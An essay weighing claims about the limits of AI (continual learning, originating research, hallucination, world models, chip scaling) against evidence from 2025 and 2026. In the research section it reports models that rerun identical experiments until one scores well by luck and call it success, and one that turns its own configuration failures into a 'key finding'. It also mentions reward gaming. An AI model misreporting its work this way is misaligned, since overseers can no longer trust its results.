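The sceptic wanted to bet and said he was fairly sure that deep learning with RL would not produce human-level AI on any timescale that mattered. The other participant offered him 20 to 1 over 25 years, a good bet for anyone more than about 95 per cent sure, but worried that the money might be worthless if human-level AI arrived. He therefore proposed a five-year bet that a two-legged robot would run over rough ground using a policy learned from scratch. The sceptic declined because such a robot would not surprise him and had nothing to do with general intelligence. A superhuman player of the video game Dota would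 not have surprised him either.

The robot bet had a task, a deadline and a permitted method. It failed because the two disagreed only about what the robot's success would mean. A scorable objection therefore also needs a result that its author does not expect and would accept as evidence against the larger claim. The panellist who spoke about Winograd schemas gave a task, a score and a date, and ruled out any excuse about technique. But he never said what a pass would imply, so RoBERTa's success half a year after the deadline did not refute anything he had said.

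Unclear wording can make a forecast hard to score even when the forecaster wants it scored. When Brundage graded his own AI forecasts for 2017, he found that he had predicted "impressive" progress without defining the word and had left out some details of how to evaluate his Atari predictions. He had to ask specialists in those subjects to help him decide whether he had been right.

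## Using the record to weigh today's arguments

Vague wording is only one way for a claim about the limits of AI to go wrong. The eight cases suggest five questions to ask of anyone who says that a capability is out of reach:

1. Does the claim name a task and a date?
2. Does it concern one training set-up, or every one?
3. Could a system gain the capability another way?
4. Does the measured gap shrink as models improve?
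5. If there is a proof, do its assumptions match real systems?

The Winograd forecast specified a task, a score and a deadline, so anyone could check it. Hadsell's objection about forgetting applied to networks trained on one task after another, and developers avoided the problem by shuffling the data. Chollet's argument applied to networks that answer in a single pass, whereas the models that learned to program worked in steps. Interference between languages shrank as translation models grew, so people had reason to doubt that it was permanent.

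The closest thing to a proof in the record is the explanation of why Marcus's network failed on odd numbers, but that explanation does not apply to a network that uses the same weights for every digit.

### Learning on the job

In a 2025 essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel wrote that he had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his production work. He rated them five out of ten at jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. His main complaint was that they start every session with the abilities they had on release, whereas a human editor gradually learns what the audience likes.

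Patel argued that writing better instructions would not solve the problem, and compared it to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student has to play from these written instructions. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the instructions became. Written notes can also omit important information. Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement that Patel had worked out with it, because its summary of the session had left out the reason for the change.

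He gave even odds that AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032. He was therefore arguing that the capability would be delayed, not that it was infeasible.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed are less impressed by language models but more hopeful that the difficulty can be overcome. In an October 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton said language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it is always approximate and needs constant updating. For instance, a delivery robot cannot learn in advance about roadworks that start this morning.

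Yet Sutton also called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He would use the ideas behind continual backpropagation, a method that keeps resetting a few little-used units to random weights. Its best-known tests examined a different problem, networks' gradual loss of the ability to learn anything new, so his claim about forgetting is still a prediction.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave the best reply to Patel in a comment on the essay. He thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that RL could work the same way. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he thinks these are only differences of degree. Another commenter, who had worked on the *AI 2027* scenario, expected models to learn on the job by the end of 2028, because AI would by then be speeding up AI research.

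The measured gap is shrinking. On Continual Learning Bench the best system closed only about a quarter of it, but that leaderboard omits the newest models. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, which is more current, has a model play an obscure board game ten times while keeping notes, and counts only the last two games. The learning score is the model's better result in those two games minus the same model's result when it plays only two games in total. In July 2026 these scores were close to zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained 5 of the game's 21 objectives through practice in one setting, and other leading models had gained 2 or 3. Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, credits Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 with the first substantial improvement over ten games.

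A card game is much easier to learn from written notes than the saxophone is. Patel's date of 2032 now looks rather late for work that a person could explain in writing, but about as reasonable as before for work that nobody can explain that way.

### Originating research

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks the full automation of open-ended research is still far off, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese republication of a Nature Portfolio report. Most tests of AI research give the agent a score to improve, whereas a researcher has to find an idea worth pursuing and recognise when it has failed. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also stresses this limitation of the tests.

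Kapoor's group tested this by giving an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers and having the papers' authors grade the results. One question was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was how to detect faults in a type of neural network. The agent had six days and $3,000 of computing for each. It ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck and caught some of its own fabrications, but the authors gave it 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6. It had chosen a hypothesis too early, failed to change course when a method didn't work, and narrowed its conclusions until they meant very little. It also left much of its time and computing unused. Some outside experts blamed the surrounding software for guiding the model too loosely.

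Epoch AI set a more definite problem, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). It gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new way of training a finished model further. It compared their results with SDPO, a recent human method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain, or 15 per cent after adjusting for slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

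Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well, and both wrote the work up as a success. Luck alone can produce such a score. If identical runs differ with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten will score about 1.5 points above the average even when the change being tested is useless.

Newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper did better but could not fully match its results. They therefore had trouble both finding an idea and carrying it out.

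Epoch also tried models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 per cent of the criteria for an employee's work. Latent Space reports that Pachocki had called Astra the automated research intern he wanted. In one of Epoch's pilot experiments, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard on any task in the November round, although Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent.

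These results are hard to square with the mathematics of the same autumn. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Two weeks earlier, a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model had proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by the third day of its run, according to Linford's *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (2026). OpenAI's AI also produced a proof in Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics. Linford's *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (2026) reports that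 physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version.

A model that helps prove what generations of mathematicians could not has contributed something original, so the claim that models cannot originate anything is wrong. Two differences between mathematics and Epoch's tasks probably explain most of the contrast. Other people had already decided that these mathematical questions were worth answering, and a proof checker accepts or rejects every step, so a lucky run cannot be mistaken for a real result.

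Failed attempts also cost less in mathematics than in AI research. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and reported solutions or progress on 372. That 9 per cent rate is excellent for famous problems when each failure costs a few dollars, but a laboratory could not afford to try 4,000 training methods at full scale.

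Within AI research, models likewise do best where there is a clear number to improve. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI system that made a piece of GPU code over 15 per cent faster than the best human version. Experts called its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". In a pilot study described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people tried to speed up a training script. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), by contrast, describes 25 machine-learning challenges in which agents had to devise their own experiments and measures, and all five models fell short of the target.

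In late 2026, the claim therefore holds for research whose success is hard to check. It is weaker as a forecast because it gives no date, and because Owen and Bye say recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

### False statements

Theorems support the argument that language models will always make things up, and people often cite OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) for it. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can only guess it if it wasn't in the training data. The share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data is a good estimate of the share that never appear. The paper shows that if 20 per cent of birthdays appear once, a model should get at least about 20 per cent of them wrong right after pretraining.

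*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) offers a theorem about every possible program. The proof numbers all programs and a list of questions, then defines the right answer to question 1 as anything other than program 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 as anything other than program 2's answer, and so on. Every program therefore gets at least one question wrong. A language model is a program, so no training method can prevent this.

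Both results are sound, but their assumptions fit real systems badly. The theorem about all programs requires a right answer to every question anyone could define and counts "I don't know" as wrong, a standard no encyclopaedia meets. The birthday result assumes that the model answers instead of declining. Kalai and colleagues themselves point out that a system with a fixed list of known answers, a calculator and "I don't know" for everything else would never make things up. In its summary of the paper, OpenAI rejects the view that these errors are inevitable.

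Kalai and colleagues partly blame the way people score tests. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, a guess can only help. They would tell the model what confidence *t* it needs to answer, and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. With *t* at 0.75, the deduction is 3. If the model is 60 per cent sure, its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should decline. At 90 per cent, the expected score is 0.6 points, so it should answer.

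OpenAI's figures for SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, show that a model can give far fewer wrong answers if it declines some questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question and got 75 per cent of the questions wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52 per cent and got only 26 per cent of all questions wrong, while answering 22 per cent correctly, compared with 24 per cent for o4-mini. More than half the answers it gave were still wrong. Both models date from 2025, so these rates are out of date.

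The claim that holds up is modest. A system that answers open questions will sometimes be wrong, as people are. Someone who wants to leave a model unsupervised mainly needs to know how often it is wrong without warning, and neither theorem gives that rate.

### A model of the world

Yann LeCun has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level AI because they lack a *world model*, an internal model that predicts what will happen next, including the effects of the system's own actions. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and started a company, AMI Labs, to build systems with world models.

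LeCun's case is strongest for physical action. Planning means comparing the results of actions before taking them. A person crossing a road predicts where the car will be and ignores how the light will fall on its bonnet. LeCun thinks a network should likewise predict an abstract summary of the next moment rather than every pixel or word. His colleagues at Meta built V-JEPA 2 on this principle in 2025. After training on more than a million hours of video and less than 62 hours of robot recordings, it could guide a robot arm to pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data.

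In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun also named a task, predicting that an object on a table will move when you push the table. He believed that no text explains this, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. Language models were answering such questions correctly by 2023. He can reply that a correct answer doesn't show that the system has an internal model of how the table and object behave.

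There is evidence for some kind of internal model. Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, its next moves changed to suit the altered board. But Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, found a much less coherent model in a transformer trained on taxi routes through New York. It gave nearly perfect directions, but when they closed 1 per cent of the streets, its accuracy fell to 67 per cent. Both networks were small and trained for a single purpose.

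Current models do much better in unfamiliar simulated settings, such as the games in ARC-AGI-3. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation describes a step change in how well the model explores new environments and how efficiently it learns them. Physical settings remain harder, as the failures with plates and laundry showed.

LeCun's claim is hard to score because it has no date and because "language model" now covers systems that train on images and video and learn by trial and error. V-JEPA 2 is also a deep network trained by gradient descent, so his disagreement with the rest of the field is over what such a network should predict. The record gives no reason to think that only one answer will work.

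### The limits of chips

Tim Dettmers, a Carnegie Mellon University researcher known for making large models run on modest hardware, bases his objection on physics. *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) starts from the observation that steady improvement takes exponentially more computing. Early studies of language models found that the part of a model's loss that training can remove is proportional to roughly (computing)^−0.05. If this relationship holds, halving that part takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computing.

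For decades, cheaper chips helped to pay for this. Dettmers thinks the ordinary gains in GPU performance per dollar ended around 2018, and that later gains came from changes nobody can repeat for long, such as calculating with less precise numbers. Once a chip has moved from 16-bit numbers to 4-bit ones, its precision can't be reduced much further. Moving data between memory and processor has also become a major constraint, and no design can eliminate the distance between them. In December 2025 he estimated that scaling had perhaps one or two years left.

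Some independent evidence supports him. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* analysed 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and predicted that progress would stop between 2027 and 2035, when transistors can't shrink any further. The study measured 32-bit arithmetic, so the ceiling is higher for AI, which uses fewer bits. Patel also expects a slowdown. The computing power used for leading models has grown more than fourfold a year, or about a thousandfold in five years, and he doesn't think chips, electricity or money can sustain that growth beyond this decade.

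The best reply is that chips are only one source of progress. For example, the cost of solving an ARC puzzle fell far more between the o3 preview and Frieder's system than better chips could explain. OpenAI's pretraining loss also began to fall faster two months after Dettmers wrote, although larger training runs may partly explain this. The one or two years he gave have not yet passed.

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which complicates the argument from physics. In an older online comment, Dettmers argued that silicon could never match the brain's density of computation because the chip would overheat, but Sutton and Javed are aiming for a trillion-parameter system that runs on 20 watts. A halt in chip progress would rule out general AI only if it needs far more computing than companies can buy by the time progress stops, and nobody knows how much it needs.

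### "Earlier objections fell, so this one will"

The five arguments give quite different answers to the five questions.

| Argument | Task and date? | Which set-ups? | Another way? | Gap shrinking? | Proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning is missing | Yes, 2028 and 2032 | Models with fixed weights | Notes, further training | Yes, where notes help | None |
| Models cannot originate research | Tasks but no date | Present agents | Make results easier to check | Yes | None |
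| False statements are unavoidable | Neither | All | Decline to answer, look things up | Yes, in OpenAI's 2025 figures | Yes, with assumptions that fit poorly |
| Language models lack a world model | One task, since passed, and no date | Prediction of text | Video, robot data, RL | Yes in games, less with robots | None |
| Chips will stop improving | A date for scaling | All that need more computing | Better algorithms | No agreed measure | Physical limits, but none on intelligence |

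People who expect rapid progress often answer all five by saying that earlier objections fell and these will too. The record partly supports them. Engineers solved, reduced or bypassed 16 of the 23 difficulties in the enlarged count within about nine years. At a constant rate, that is about 12 per cent a year, so a difficulty that stands today has roughly a one-in-three chance of giving way within three years. The real rate may be higher now that AI does part of the research, but success within three years is still far from certain.

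It is sound to infer that a new objection will fail when it resembles earlier ones that failed. The objection about continual learning is a good example, because the shortcoming comes from one way of using models, there are other ways to achieve the capability, and the measured gap has begun to close.

The argument that an objection will fall because earlier ones did fails when the objection resembles those that still stand. Someone who argued in 2018 that reward gaming would disappear because AI had learned to play Atari games would have been wrong, since stronger training against a flawed reward made the problem worse. Defences against adversarial examples face attackers who adapt to them. Language models still need enormous amounts of text because developers could find more of it and had little reason to make the models learn from less. An objection can also remain true after developers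 find a way around it. Carmack's game-playing agents, for example, still show forgetting when they return to an old game.

A record of success does not remove mathematical or physical limits. *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* quotes the joke that the number of people predicting the death of Moore's law doubles every two years. Their repeated mistakes are a reason to distrust the next predicted date, but transistors still have a minimum size.

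### "Today's systems fail, so later ones will"

The opposite error is to treat a measurement of current systems as a limit on future ones. This error is tempting because the measurement is usually right. Epoch AI launched its board-game test with an article titled *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*. The title was accurate for the models Epoch had tried, but it was out of date within months.

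People also keep citing old figures. On 8 November 2026 a reader commented under Hong and colleagues' article that the best agent on the Remote Labor Index had completed 2.5 per cent of projects. That figure was about a year old, and Anthropic published a score of 41.3 per cent the next day.

A good explanation of the failure makes this error more likely. Chollet could explain exactly why a smooth mapping would need an impossible number of examples to learn to program, which made the failure look inevitable. But his explanation described the system he had in mind, and researchers could build a different one. The same caution applies to Patel's saxophone example and LeCun's table example.

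Present failures justify pessimism over short periods. At the constant rate above, a difficulty that is unsolved today has about an 88 per cent chance of remaining unsolved a year from now, but only about a 27 per cent chance of remaining unsolved in ten years. The panellist who doubted that Winograd scores would reach 80 per cent was right about the next two years, but would have been wrong about the next three.

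An argument from a gap that has stayed open through several generations of models is also sound, provided it draws conclusions only about the method that failed. Base models' scores on Chollet's original ARC puzzles hardly rose as the models grew. This was strong evidence that size alone would not solve the puzzles, but weak evidence about models that could reason at length and test their guesses.

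Epoch's tests of its own work come close to avoiding both errors. Hong et al. report that their colleague Anson Ho tried to automate his job in February. AI failed every task, and he predicted that this would change by the end of the decade. In October the group dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt.
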